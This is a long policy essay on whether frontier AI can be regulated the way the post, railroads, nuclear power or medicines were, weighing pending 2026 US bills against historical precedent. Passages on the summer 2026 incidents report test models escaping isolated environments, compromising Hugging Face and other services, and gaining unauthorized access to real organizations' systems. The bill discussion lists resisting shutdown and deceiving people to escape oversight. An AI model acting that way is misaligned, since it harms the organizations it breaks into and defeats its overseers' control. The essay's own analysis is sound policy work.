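# Can frontier AI be regulated like railroads, the post, nuclear power or medicines?

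## What is being compared when AI is likened to older industries?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies build at very high cost. Most of those companies are American, and Congress has not yet decided how much the federal government should control what they make. People debating that decision often compare AI to older industries such as railroads, the mail, nuclear power, medicines, aircraft and banking. Some use these comparisons to argue that government can manage a dangerous technology, and others to argue that it cannot.

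In *Bern notice*, a September 2026 column for The Blaze, Justin Haskins criticizes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a federal department to control advanced AI. Haskins accepts that the dangers should be taken seriously, but he has doubts about the government's record. The Postal Service reported a net loss of $9 billion in fiscal year 2025. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had record ridership and revenue that year but still reported an adjusted operating loss of $598.4 million. The federal government ran a $2 trillion deficit in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026.

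Haskins acknowledges that these comparisons do not prove that a federal AI regulator would fail, and that running a railroad or a postal network is plainly a different job from regulating AI. Overseeing frontier AI would, if anything, be harder. He uses the figures to ask how confident Americans can be that Washington could oversee a technology that its own developers find hard to understand and control.

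Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, draws the opposite conclusion from this history. In a *New York Times* op-ed published around the end of September, she argues that American democracy has successfully built and regulated powerful technologies "from railroads to nuclear energy", and that letting AI companies police themselves assumes it cannot manage risk. She also cites nationally chartered banks and dangerous pharmaceuticals. She wants prosecutors and regulators to enforce the laws that already cover AI companies, such as product liability, negligence and consumer protection law, and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and the breakup of the largest AI companies.

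Both arguments cite railroads, one as a failure and the other as a success. Haskins means a passenger service the government itself provides, while Khan means an industry of private companies whose conduct the government policed.

### Frontier AI and the bills before Congress

A company trains a model by having computers process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well. The company has to guard these learned numbers, called the model weights, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. They also use models in their own work, known as internal deployment, often before any public release.

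By late 2026 these models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little human supervision, including writing and running software and doing AI research. In November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

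The two kinds of fear are misuse, in which a person uses a model to break into computers or help design a weapon, and loss of control, in which a system does things that its developers did not intend and cannot readily stop. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 made loss of control less hypothetical. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in late July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had got into four more services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta acknowledged a similar case.

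People disagree about how much worse things could get. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, in a post quoted in the Times Leader's editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the industry's warnings as self-serving "hype and puffery", though Goble (2026) sensibly replies in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist.

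No federal statute on frontier AI was in force at the start of December 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that a June executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. At the end of September the heads of the main companies signed a legally non-binding accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee AI development. In WBOI's interview *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), Khan agreed that the accord put the fox in charge of the henhouse.

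WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* lists several bills that were pending by mid-September. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license independent organizations to assess AI companies, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. A proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find ways to detect and control AI agents.

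The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further than these. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban also covers systems that could easily be modified to reach human-level performance. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* reports that the pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that would change yearly. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment,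 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

The widest-reaching clause concerns "precursor" traits. The bill names six:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research;
- getting into protected infrastructure without permission;
- resisting shutdown;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
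- improving itself autonomously;
- deceiving people to escape oversight.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. Yet the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to hack into computers and automate research toward smarter AI, and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already make. From the text, that looks right, although Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Some supporters of strong regulation also object. Gary Marcus, who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, can see a case for a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a permanent ban that the United States would adopt alone.

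Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and that both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee afterward. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. Casar has suggested a "skinny" version that would cover only AI that builds better AI.

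### Five roles for government

When Haskins and Khan speak of what government did with older industries, they run together at least five different activities.

Government can be an operator, running a service itself. The Postal Service, for example, employs the carriers, sets the routes and delivers the letters.

A government can regulate an industry economically, using rules on prices, access and fair treatment to restrain companies with market power. As Goble recounts, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required railroad charges to be "reasonable and just" and banned discriminatory rates. The railroads remained privately owned.

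Safety regulation sets rules on design, operation and inspection to prevent harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which dates from 1970, limits workers' exposure to asbestos and lead. An employer does not need the agency's permission to open a factory, but must comply with the limits once the factory is running.

Approval regulation requires companies to get permission in advance. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it.

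Finally, government can supervise self-regulation. American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and can overrule it. The White House accord on AI has the industry regulate itself but lacks the government supervision essential to this role. Michael Hiltzik, in his Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*, finds no mention of government oversight in the accord.

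Haskins's figures are only loosely relevant to the department that Sanders and Casar propose. The Postal Service and Amtrak operate services, while the department would write safety rules and approve or refuse models. An operating loss is the gap between what a service earns and what it costs, which depends partly on the duties Congress attaches to the service. The federal deficit is even less relevant, since it results from the taxes and spending that Congress votes for. The figures could be read more generously as signs of how well Washington manages anything complicated, but the natural evidence for that would be the record of agencies that license reactors or review drugs, which Haskins does not discuss.

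His other argument is that an agency that decides which models may exist could favor politically connected companies or push an ideological cause, and that companies could capture it and make it serve their own interests. This argument is based on the powers in the bill rather than an analogy, so it doesn't depend on whether the Postal Service makes a profit.

Khan's list has the opposite weakness, because it combines different kinds of regulation. Railroads are her example of success, but the early federal achievement was economic regulation. Nuclear plants and medicines are regulated through safety rules and approvals, while national banks operate under federal charters and continuous supervision. Stopping unfair freight rates does not show that a government can judge whether an AI model is safe. To say that an industry was regulated "successfully," one must also say by what measure and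 by what date. Hiltzik, who agrees with Khan about existing law, observes that regulation of technology almost always arrives after the damage. The stock market crashed in 1929, and the Securities and Exchange Commission followed in 1934. Physicians identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust came in 1969. Much of what Khan calls success therefore consists of good rules that came late. Whether that is good enough for AI is one of the main points on which her critics and allies disagree.

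### How an analogy supports a policy, and how it misleads

An argument from an older industry has four steps, though people seldom state them all: (1) a policy worked in the older industry, (2) it worked because the industry had certain features, (3) AI has those features too, and (4) AI has no other feature that would defeat the policy. The second step matters most, because the shared features must be the ones that made the old policy work. Public debate tends to focus on whether AI is "like" the older industry, which settles little because any two technologies are alike in some respects.

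A danger shared with nuclear weapons would be a reason to control AI, but not evidence that the same method of control would work. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND study, lists three similarities between nuclear technology and AI: both have peaceful and military uses, both require a great deal of expertise and equipment, and some people regard both as a threat to humanity's survival. The expense and difficulty probably helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons. But the control regime focused on physical things that governments could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, whereas AI development produces digital files. Vermeer argues that the nuclear model will have limited use for AI unless somebody finds physical assets that can serve the same purpose.

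Encryption, the software that scrambles data so that outsiders cannot read it, is a closer match in this respect, but a discouraging one. The US government tried to hold back strong encryption with export controls but could not stop the algorithms and programs from spreading. Free-speech protections also put the legal basis for the controls in doubt. Of the four technologies that Vermeer compares (the others are nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering), encryption is the only one he classes as lacking controllable physical assets. He warns policymakers against relying substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. Four cases, chosen largely because influential people were already invoking them, cannot establish a general law, but they suggest examining whether a technology has physical assets that can be controlled.

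The choice of episode can matter as much as the choice of industry. In the early 1970s scientists voluntarily halted certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Laboratories everywhere observed the halt, and the work resumed under agreed restrictions after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genomes he had edited as embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations and after public calls for a moratorium. Genetic engineering therefore offers a precedent both to supporters of a voluntary pause in AI, who can cite Asilomar, and to opponents, who can cite the 2018 case. Vermeer's account suggests that the outcomes differed partly because, by the time of embryo editing, scientists no longer agreed on what the rules should be.

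An analogy also draws attention to a particular risk. In an essay for *Critical AI*, Ellen Goodman describes four analogies that proponents of regulation use. Nuclear weapons suggest catastrophe, consumer products suggest a range of harms to the user, medicines suggest a review before release, and pollution suggests a variety of legal tools. She expects AI law to borrow from many precedents without committing to any single one. Speakers in the 2026 debate do switch freely between analogies. Sanders has spoken of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in June that the most powerful systems may soon look less like airplanes and automobiles and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". The Times Leader editorial compares AI companies that ask for regulation to a Nevada power company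 defending its monopoly.

Researchers have some evidence that such comparisons affect policy, but much of it concerns metaphors for what AI is, such as a mind or a tool, and bears only indirectly on comparisons with regulated industries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites work showing that metaphorical framing influences policy preferences. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical analysis, argues that AI metaphors shape regulatory responses and become hard to abandon even after people recognize their faults. Respondents in *From tools to thieves* (2025) likened AI to an assistant, an electronic brain, a know-it-all friend and a wolf in sheep's clothing, and people who see AI as helpful could favor different laws from those who see it as a hidden threat.

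### Six tests for a comparison

Six questions help to decide whether a policy from an older industry would work for frontier AI.

1. What problem was the old policy solving? Congress regulated railroad rates because the railroads' hold on interstate commerce gave them enormous economic power, and a fair freight rate does nothing to prevent a collision. AI raises both sorts of problem. Khan's proposal to break up the largest companies addresses the conflicts of interest that arise when one firm controls a technology, its inputs and its distribution. Her proposal for mandatory tests addresses danger. A precedent for one is no support for the other.

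2. Can inspectors find and count the thing they regulate? A mine or a reactor stays where it is. Model weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. The drafters of the Sanders–Casar bill gave the regulator something to count by setting a threshold in training operations. That figure records how much computing went into a model, which is at best a rough guide to how dangerous the model is.

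3. Can anyone measure safety before use? Approval regulation depends on a yes. The precursor clause would require officials to recognize traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and Teknofilo raises the obvious difficulty of measuring a dangerous capability before it has done any harm. The Hugging Face breach adds another, because it happened while OpenAI was testing the models. A rule that took effect only at public release would have come too late.

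4. How fast does the thing change? The Occupational Safety and Health Administration spent the 1970s getting its standards for asbestos, lead and carcinogens under way, and asbestos in 1980 was the same mineral it had been in 1970. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models have been improving at double their earlier pace. A rule about what such models can do may need revision before the agency has finished writing it.

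5. Who holds the expertise? If nearly everyone who understands a product works for the companies that sell it, a regulator has to hire those people, train its own or take the companies' word. The last course invites capture. Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column raises this concern about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's small AI testing center. OpenAI wants it to be the primary federal overseer of AI, yet virtually every AI company belongs to a consortium on AI standards at its parent agency.

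6. Does a failure stay contained? A train wreck harms the people on and near the train, and investigators can study the wreckage before the next one. Many older safety rules came out of accidents in this way, which is tolerable only while each accident stays small enough to learn from. The same test applies to a regulator's own mistakes. Haskins would rather leave much of AI regulation to the states, because an error or an act of capture in one state need not spread to the others, whereas a federal error reaches the whole country at once. That is a real advantage for rules whose effects stop at the state line. It is much weaker for a model that people can use from anywhere, or for an agent that can break into a company in another state.

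## What does the postal network show about governing AI?

The US Postal Service lost $6.5 billion in the fiscal year ending in September 2026, less than the $9 billion loss that Haskins cited for the previous year. It took in $82.9 billion and spent $89.4 billion, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Postal Service reports $6.5 billion loss for fiscal 2026* (2026), which relays a summary by an association of federal employees. Only the part of that loss caused by bad management, rather than by duties that Congress imposes, would count against a future AI agency.

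### Where the losses come from

The Postal Service must deliver to everyone. It serves more than 172 million addresses and generally pays for the work out of postage rather than taxes, as Daily Voice's *Major Service Changes Could Be Coming, USPS Warns* explains. That arrangement worked while people sent a lot of letters. In fiscal 2026, First-Class Mail volume fell by another 2.2 billion pieces, or 5.1 percent, but carriers still had to cover the same streets. Suppose a route costs $1,000 a day to run and carries 2,000 pieces, so each piece must bring in 50 cents. If volume falls by 5 percent, that rises to about 53 cents, even without inflation.

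Retirement costs are the other large burden. NJTODAY.NEWS lists about $5.6 billion of them, made up of $2.97 billion toward a shortfall in the older federal pension plan, $1.88 billion toward a shortfall in the newer one and $726 million for retirees' health care. Congress decides how the Postal Service must fund these promises, and it has not always decided well. A 2006 law made the Postal Service set aside about $5.5 billion a year for future retirees' health care, which few other employers have to do. Those charges made up most of its reported losses over the following decade, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2022.

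The Postal Service also publishes a "controllable loss", which leaves out most of these retirement costs and some accounting changes in workers' compensation. That loss fell only slightly, from $2.73 billion in 2025 to $2.38 billion in 2026, while the headline loss shrank by $2.5 billion. Quad's *Postal, Paper & Logistics update* (2026), from the Postal Service's largest customer, reports that workers' compensation expenses fell by $2.4 billion, which helps to explain the gap. That expense changes with actuaries' estimates of what old injury claims will cost, so the headline loss is a poor guide to how well the Postal Service was run that year.

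The Postal Service's finances are still unhealthy. Pensions are part of the cost of employing letter carriers, and even without them it would have lost $2.4 billion. In April the Postal Service stopped paying its regular contributions to the newer pension plan to save cash, and it still owes that money. Postmaster General David Steiner wants Congress to lift the retirement mandates or provide more money, and has warned of deep cuts to post offices and services if it does neither, as Tom Sanders (2026) reports in *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery*.

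Amtrak's losses have a similar origin. In fiscal 2026 it carried a record 37.1 million passengers and cut its adjusted loss to $492.7 million, according to Shepardson (2026), in *USA-La compagnie ferroviaire Amtrak bat son record de fréquentation en 2026*. The adjusted figure understates the full loss because it leaves out depreciation and the cost of planning capital projects. For fiscal 2025, the year Haskins used, the Eno Center for Transportation, in *Amtrak Reports Smaller Losses, Higher Ridership in FY 2025*, puts the full operating loss at $1.76 billion, nearly three times that year's adjusted loss.

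The Eno Center's breakdown of the adjusted loss is more useful than either total:

| Amtrak service, fiscal 2025 | Adjusted result |
|---|---|
| Northeast Corridor (Boston to Washington) | $352.5 million profit |
| Routes that states help pay for | $230.1 million loss |
| Long-distance routes | $621.8 million loss |
| Infrastructure and other business | $99.1 million loss |
| Total | $598.4 million loss |

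Amtrak's long-distance trains, which run on routes of more than 750 miles, lost more money than Amtrak did overall. On the Sunset Limited, between New Orleans and Los Angeles, costs were almost $1 per passenger mile, compared with about 18 cents on an average airline. A private company would probably drop such a train. But these routes cross many states, and those states' senators want to keep them. When Amtrak proposed in 2018 to replace part of the Chicago–Los Angeles train with buses, the Senate voted 95 to 4 to protect it.

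Canada's public operators lose money too. Canada Post lost C$451 million before tax in the three months to September 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada Post loss narrows to $451M as parcel business begins to bounce back* (2026). The passenger railway VIA Rail covered 58 percent of its operating costs from its own revenue in 2025, as Mass Transit reports in *VIA Rail Canada unveils 2025 annual report*. Amtrak covered 86.8 percent that year, though its revenue includes payments from states. One neighboring country is thin evidence, but it suggests that the losses have more to do with the kind of service than with the US government.

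Haskins could have found better evidence of mismanagement in the work of Amtrak's inspector general. Mass Transit's *Amtrak OIG identifies top management challenges for next two fiscal years* describes how Amtrak lost more than two years on an order for long-distance trains because the designs were unrealistic and it had to put the order out to bid again. The inspector general also found weaknesses in how Amtrak awards contracts. These are failures of competence in buying and building things, so they would worry someone who wanted the government to build its own AI more than someone who wanted it to inspect AI built by others.

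### The regulator that delivers no mail

The closest postal counterpart to an AI regulator is the Postal Regulatory Commission, a separate agency that oversees the Postal Service. The president appoints its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In the mid-2020s, the commission had roughly 80 staff and a budget of about $20 million a year. The Postal Service employs roughly 600,000 people.

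The commission reviews new postal prices before they take effect, hears complaints, and judges each year whether prices and delivery times met the law's requirements. It also gives a nonbinding opinion on any plan to change service nationwide. In January 2025 the commission concluded that a plan to reorganize mail transport rested on overestimated savings and would slow rural mail, but the Postal Service went ahead with the plan.

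The postal regulator's main power is the price cap. In 2006, Congress divided postal products into two groups. Parcels are "competitive" because customers can use other carriers, so the Postal Service may charge any price that covers its costs. Letters, advertising mail and periodicals are "market dominant", and the average price of each class in this group may rise no faster than consumer prices. If inflation is 3 percent, the Postal Service can raise stamp prices by 4 percent and business letter prices by 2 percent, as long as the average increase for the class stays within the limit.

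A price cap tied to inflation does not adjust when each carrier has fewer letters to deliver. The 2006 law required the commission to review the system after ten years. The commission began in December 2016, found a year later that the cap was not keeping the Postal Service financially sound, and finished new rules in November 2020. The new formula allows larger price increases when the amount of mail per address falls, and a further increase to pay off pension debts. The price of a stamp rose from 55 cents in 2020 to 78 cents in July 2025.

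The Postal Service now wants the commission to abolish the cap, or at least reset prices at a level that covers costs, according to USPS's *U.S. Postal Service Reports Second Quarter Fiscal Year 2026 Results* (2026). In April 2026 the commission took a smaller step, temporarily letting the Postal Service spend the money from the pension allowance on running the mail, subject to conditions.

Because of the cap, the Postal Service's $6.5 billion loss is not enough on its own to judge the commission. A strict cap protects people who have no other way to send a letter, but it also makes the loss bigger, so the commission could do one part of its job well and still add to the loss. The commission bears some of the blame, since under the law it is also meant to keep the Postal Service solvent.

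The postal network offers some encouragement to supporters of an AI regulator. A few dozen specialists can supervise an enormous organization when they oversee only one, when it has to give them access to its records, and when they check things that are easy to count, such as prices, volumes and delivery times. However, several competing companies build AI models, and the models' dangerous abilities are not easy to count. The commission's slow pace is also less encouraging, since it needed almost four years to revise a pricing formula for an industry that changes by a few percent a year.

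### How the Post Office became good at its job

Until 1971, the Postal Service was a cabinet department called the Post Office Department. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes the department of a century ago as one of the strongest agencies in American government.

For much of the 19th century, the party that won the presidency gave postmasters' jobs to its supporters. Carpenter credits the Railway Mail Service, whose clerks sorted letters aboard moving trains, with changing this. Clerks had to learn thousands of post offices and the train connections that served them, so party loyalty alone did not qualify someone for the work. Supervisors tested the clerks regularly and counted their errors. The service produced career officials who understood the whole network, and some of them rose to run the department.

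These officials then developed policies of their own. The department began delivering mail to farmhouses in 1896 as a small experiment, and by the time Congress made rural delivery permanent in 1902, farmers across the country were demanding it. Savings accounts at post offices followed in 1910 and parcel post in 1913, despite opposition from bankers and private express companies. Carpenter argues that politicians deferred to the department because it could do things that nobody else could, and because it had a good reputation among groups as different as farmers, merchants and moral reformers, so neither party could easily dismiss it.

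The Post Office is a counterexample to the idea that Washington cannot manage anything complicated, but it is not a typical case. Carpenter also studied the Interior Department in the same period, and it never gained comparable independence. Postal officials learned by running the mail for decades. An AI regulator would not train frontier models, so it would have to learn from people who do, and it would have far less time.

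The department also had postal inspectors, who investigated mail theft. They investigated mail fraud too after Congress made it a federal crime in 1872. The department handled the letters itself, which gave its inspectors an advantage that AI inspectors would lack.

### A treaty that enforced itself

The mail also led to one of the first international bodies for a technical service. Before 1874, the price of a letter abroad depended on agreements between pairs of countries and could vary with the letter's route. In October of that year, 22 countries signed a treaty in Bern that created what became the Universal Postal Union. They agreed to treat their territories as a single postal area with broadly uniform rates. Each country would carry the others' mail and keep the postage it collected, on the assumption that most letters get a reply. A small office in Bern shared information and helped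 settle accounts. The union is now an agency of the United Nations.

Rival powers cooperated through the Universal Postal Union for generations, which is some encouragement for people who want an international body for AI. But the postal treaty largely enforced itself, because a country that refused foreign letters would soon find other countries refusing its own, and everyone would notice. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would be harder to enforce, because each country could gain by secretly breaking its promise while benefiting from the others' restraint, and a secret training run is harder to detect than undelivered mail. The union is a better model for shared technical rules, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents, where every country gains by using the same one.

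Even the postal rules had to change as trade changed. By the 2010s, the payments that countries made for delivering each other's packages favored exporters such as China, and in 2018 the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union. The union's members agreed on new rates the following year.

### Censorship through the mail

The history of the mail gives much stronger support to Haskins's other argument, that officials could use control over AI for political ends. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which made it a crime to mail contraceptives, abortion drugs, information on how to get them, or anything "obscene, lewd, or lascivious". Anthony Comstock, an anti-vice campaigner, lobbied for the law and then enforced it for four decades as a special agent of the Post Office.

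The vague wording gave him wide discretion. In 1879 a court convicted D. M. Bennett, the editor of an anti-religious newspaper, for mailing a pamphlet that attacked marriage. Prosecutors indicted the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger in 1914 over articles in her magazine. During the First World War, Postmaster General Albert Burleson used the new Espionage Act against socialist and antiwar publications. He barred an issue of *The Masses* from the mail and took away the *Milwaukee Leader*'s right to cheap postage, without which a newspaper could hardly survive. The Supreme Court upheld his decision on the *Leader* in 1921. In 1946, in a case about *Esquire*, the court finally ruled that a postmaster general could not withdraw cheap postage from a magazine because he thought it did not serve the public good. The ban on mailing contraceptives lasted until 1971.

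Carpenter argues that the postal department's campaigns against obscenity and lotteries helped strengthen it by winning the loyalty of moral reformers. The department's skill made it a more effective censor. The designers of an AI agency therefore cannot assume that good staff will prevent abuse, and must also limit the agency's powers.

Comstock's power depended on a vaguely worded statute, officials' control over a service that publishers could not do without, and courts that deferred to those officials for decades. The Sanders–Casar bill would also rely on broad terms, such as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Deciding whether a model can help to build a weapon is a different task from judging a pamphlet. But a company that needs officials' permission to release its next model has a strong reason to tailor its current model's answers about politics to please them. A narrow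 list of dangers, written reasons for each refusal, and quick access to a court would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### A public option for AI

One AI proposal does resemble the post, because the government would build and run AI itself. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal make the case for it in a 2024 paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They describe AI as a supply chain with four layers: chips, the data centers that use them, data and models, and applications. They want the government to own data centers, organize public data, train its own models and hire the people to do all this, while private companies continue to operate. They also want the government to regulate those companies' market power, much as it regulates public utilities.

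Part of their case is that a government dependent on a few companies' models has little bargaining power over price or terms. They cite Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network Ukraine relied on in its war with Russia, as an example of one person being able to undermine American policy. They also expect companies to neglect work that earns little, such as improving benefits for veterans. Officials who build AI themselves would gain expertise, as the railway clerks did, and be better at judging what companies try to sell them.

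Some opponents of heavy AI regulation also like the idea, at least for research. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, criticizes a California bill to regulate AI but argues for a publicly owned research cloud. At the time, Stanford University had several hundred of the most advanced chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Universities could not keep up, so much of the knowledge about how advanced AI works stayed inside companies. The essay argues that the federal government should build the cloud rather than California, partly because states would compete for scarce chips and have little experience with supercomputers. The federal government already runs some of the world's largest, although they were designed for scientific simulations rather than for training large AI models.

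The obvious objection to a public AI service is its cost. Federal planners estimated that a national research service would need $2.6 billion over six years. Meta's 350,000 chips alone would have cost about $10 billion, at around $30,000 each. The planned service could support a lot of academic research but could not keep pace with the leading companies.

It is also doubtful that the government could build such systems well. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that it has long paid contractors for technical work, with failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website, and they propose hiring experts to fix this. The federal AI programs they reviewed in 2024 still relied on private companies for at least some of their computing. The relevant warning from Amtrak is its trouble ordering trains, not its operating losses.

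Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to be more accountable than private AI because Congress, the courts and the press would watch it. The Comstock Act is a reason for caution, since Congress passed it and the courts upheld it. If millions of people came to rely on a government chatbot, whoever held power would be tempted to influence its answers. Limiting public AI to research and the government's own work would avoid most of that danger, but would make it much less like the post.

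Even a well-run public system would not make private models safe. The Post Office could police the mail because it had a legal monopoly on most letters. A public AI laboratory alongside OpenAI and Anthropic would control only its own models, and could not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. Competition from a safer public model would put little pressure on the companies, because the victims of such a break-in may not be customers who could switch. The laboratory could provide the government with experts and computers to test private models, but Congress would still have to pass a law requiring the companies to hand over those models.

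## Could AI companies be regulated as common carriers or public utilities?

Alongside their plan for public AI, Sitaraman and Pascal want rules for private AI companies, several of them taken from railroad law. A common carrier is a business that must by law serve all comers on reasonable and equal terms. A public utility provides an essential service, and a public authority sets or supervises its prices, access and duty to serve. American railroads were both for most of a century, while the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency, supervised their prices. Congress created the commission to deal with prices, and it took on safety work later.

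### Why railroads charged some customers so much

Suppose a railroad line costs $10 million a year to own and maintain, however much it carries, and each ton of freight adds $1 for fuel and labor. If the line carries 10 million tons a year, the average cost is $2 a ton. If a second company builds a parallel line and takes half the traffic, the average cost on both lines rises to $3. Economists call a market like this a natural monopoly, because one company can supply it more cheaply than two.

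When two railroads competed, they often fell into a rate war. With the track already laid, any price above $1 a ton was better than an empty car, but a company that charged $1.10 everywhere could never pay for its track. Railroads made up the difference where customers had no alternative. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, recounts in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) that a farmer in a town with one railroad might pay twice as much per ton as a shipper on a longer route with several. Many of those farmers had bought their land from the railroad, which had received it as a federal subsidy.

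Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for reasons other than the cost of serving them. Some of it was hard for railroads to avoid, because they had to cover the cost of the track. But they also gave secret rebates to big shippers such as Standard Oil, which helped those shippers drive smaller competitors out of business.

Lawmakers tried several remedies. They required railroads to publish their rates, which made secret rebates easier to detect. Equal-access rules stopped a railroad from favoring one customer or town over another in the same position. Rules separating business lines kept railroads from competing with their own customers. A railroad that owned a coal mine could overcharge rival mines or leave them short of cars, so in 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

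### Twenty years to get a working commission

The states acted first. In the early 1870s, Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, named after a farmers' organization, the Grange. Some of these laws set maximum rates directly, while others left it to permanent commissions to secure "just and reasonable" rates (Phenomenal World, 2025). The Massachusetts commission could do little more than investigate and publish its advice, but railroads there usually complied because they knew the legislature stood behind it, according to a Senate committee quoted in Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*. In 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the states' power to regulate rates.

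The court changed course in 1886. The Wabash railroad charged 15 cents per 100 pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents from Gilman, Illinois, which was 86 miles closer to New York. Illinois law forbade charging more for the shorter trip. The court ruled that Illinois could not apply its law to a journey that crossed state lines, even to the part inside Illinois, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Congress had passed no law on railroad rates, so nobody could yet regulate them on interstate journeys.

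Congress, which had debated railroad bills for more than a decade, filled the gap a little over three months later with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. The act required railroads to publish their rates and keep them reasonable. It barred them from giving any shipper or place an "undue or unreasonable preference" and from charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line under similar circumstances. Five commissioners heard complaints, but they had to ask a court to enforce their order if a railroad ignored it.

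The Supreme Court then greatly weakened the act in two 1897 rulings. In May it ruled that the commission could declare an existing rate unreasonable but could not set a new one, since Congress had not clearly given it that power. A railroad that lost a case could therefore cut its rate slightly and make the shipper start again. In November the court ruled that competition from other routes could count as a difference in circumstances, which excused much of the short-haul pricing that had angered farmers. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought the decision went far to make the commission "a useless body, for all practical purposes". Between 1887 and 1905, railroads won 15 of the 16 commission cases that reached the Supreme Court.

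In *Building a new American state*, the political scientist Stephen Skowronek explains why effective railroad regulation took so long. In 1877 the national government worked mainly through courts and political parties, and neither had much reason to hand power to professional administrators. Until about 1900, reformers could only make limited changes to the old arrangements, such as creating the weak commission of 1887. Over the next two decades they built stronger institutions, although Congress and the president kept fighting over who would control them. Skowronek found the same pattern outside railroad regulation, in the army and the civil service.

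The Hepburn Act of 1906 finally let the commission set maximum rates, which took effect unless a court suspended them. It also let the commission dictate how railroads kept their accounts, so officials could see what a service cost. The commission's staff grew from fewer than 200 people in 1905 to more than 500 by 1909.

An AI agency would have a far more professional civil service, but courts could still limit its powers as they did in 1897. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that communications law did not allow the Federal Communications Commission to treat internet providers as common carriers. An agency that tried to impose common-carrier duties on AI companies under an old or vague statute would probably lose too.

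### Did the railroads capture the commission?

By mid-century the commission had plenty of power and often used it badly. Congress gave it control over interstate trucking in 1935. It kept new truckers out and discouraged trucks and trains from undercutting each other's rates. In 1961 the Southern Railway introduced a large aluminum grain car, the Big John, and asked to cut its grain rates by about 60 percent. Competing carriers objected, and the railway fought for about four years to get the lower rates.

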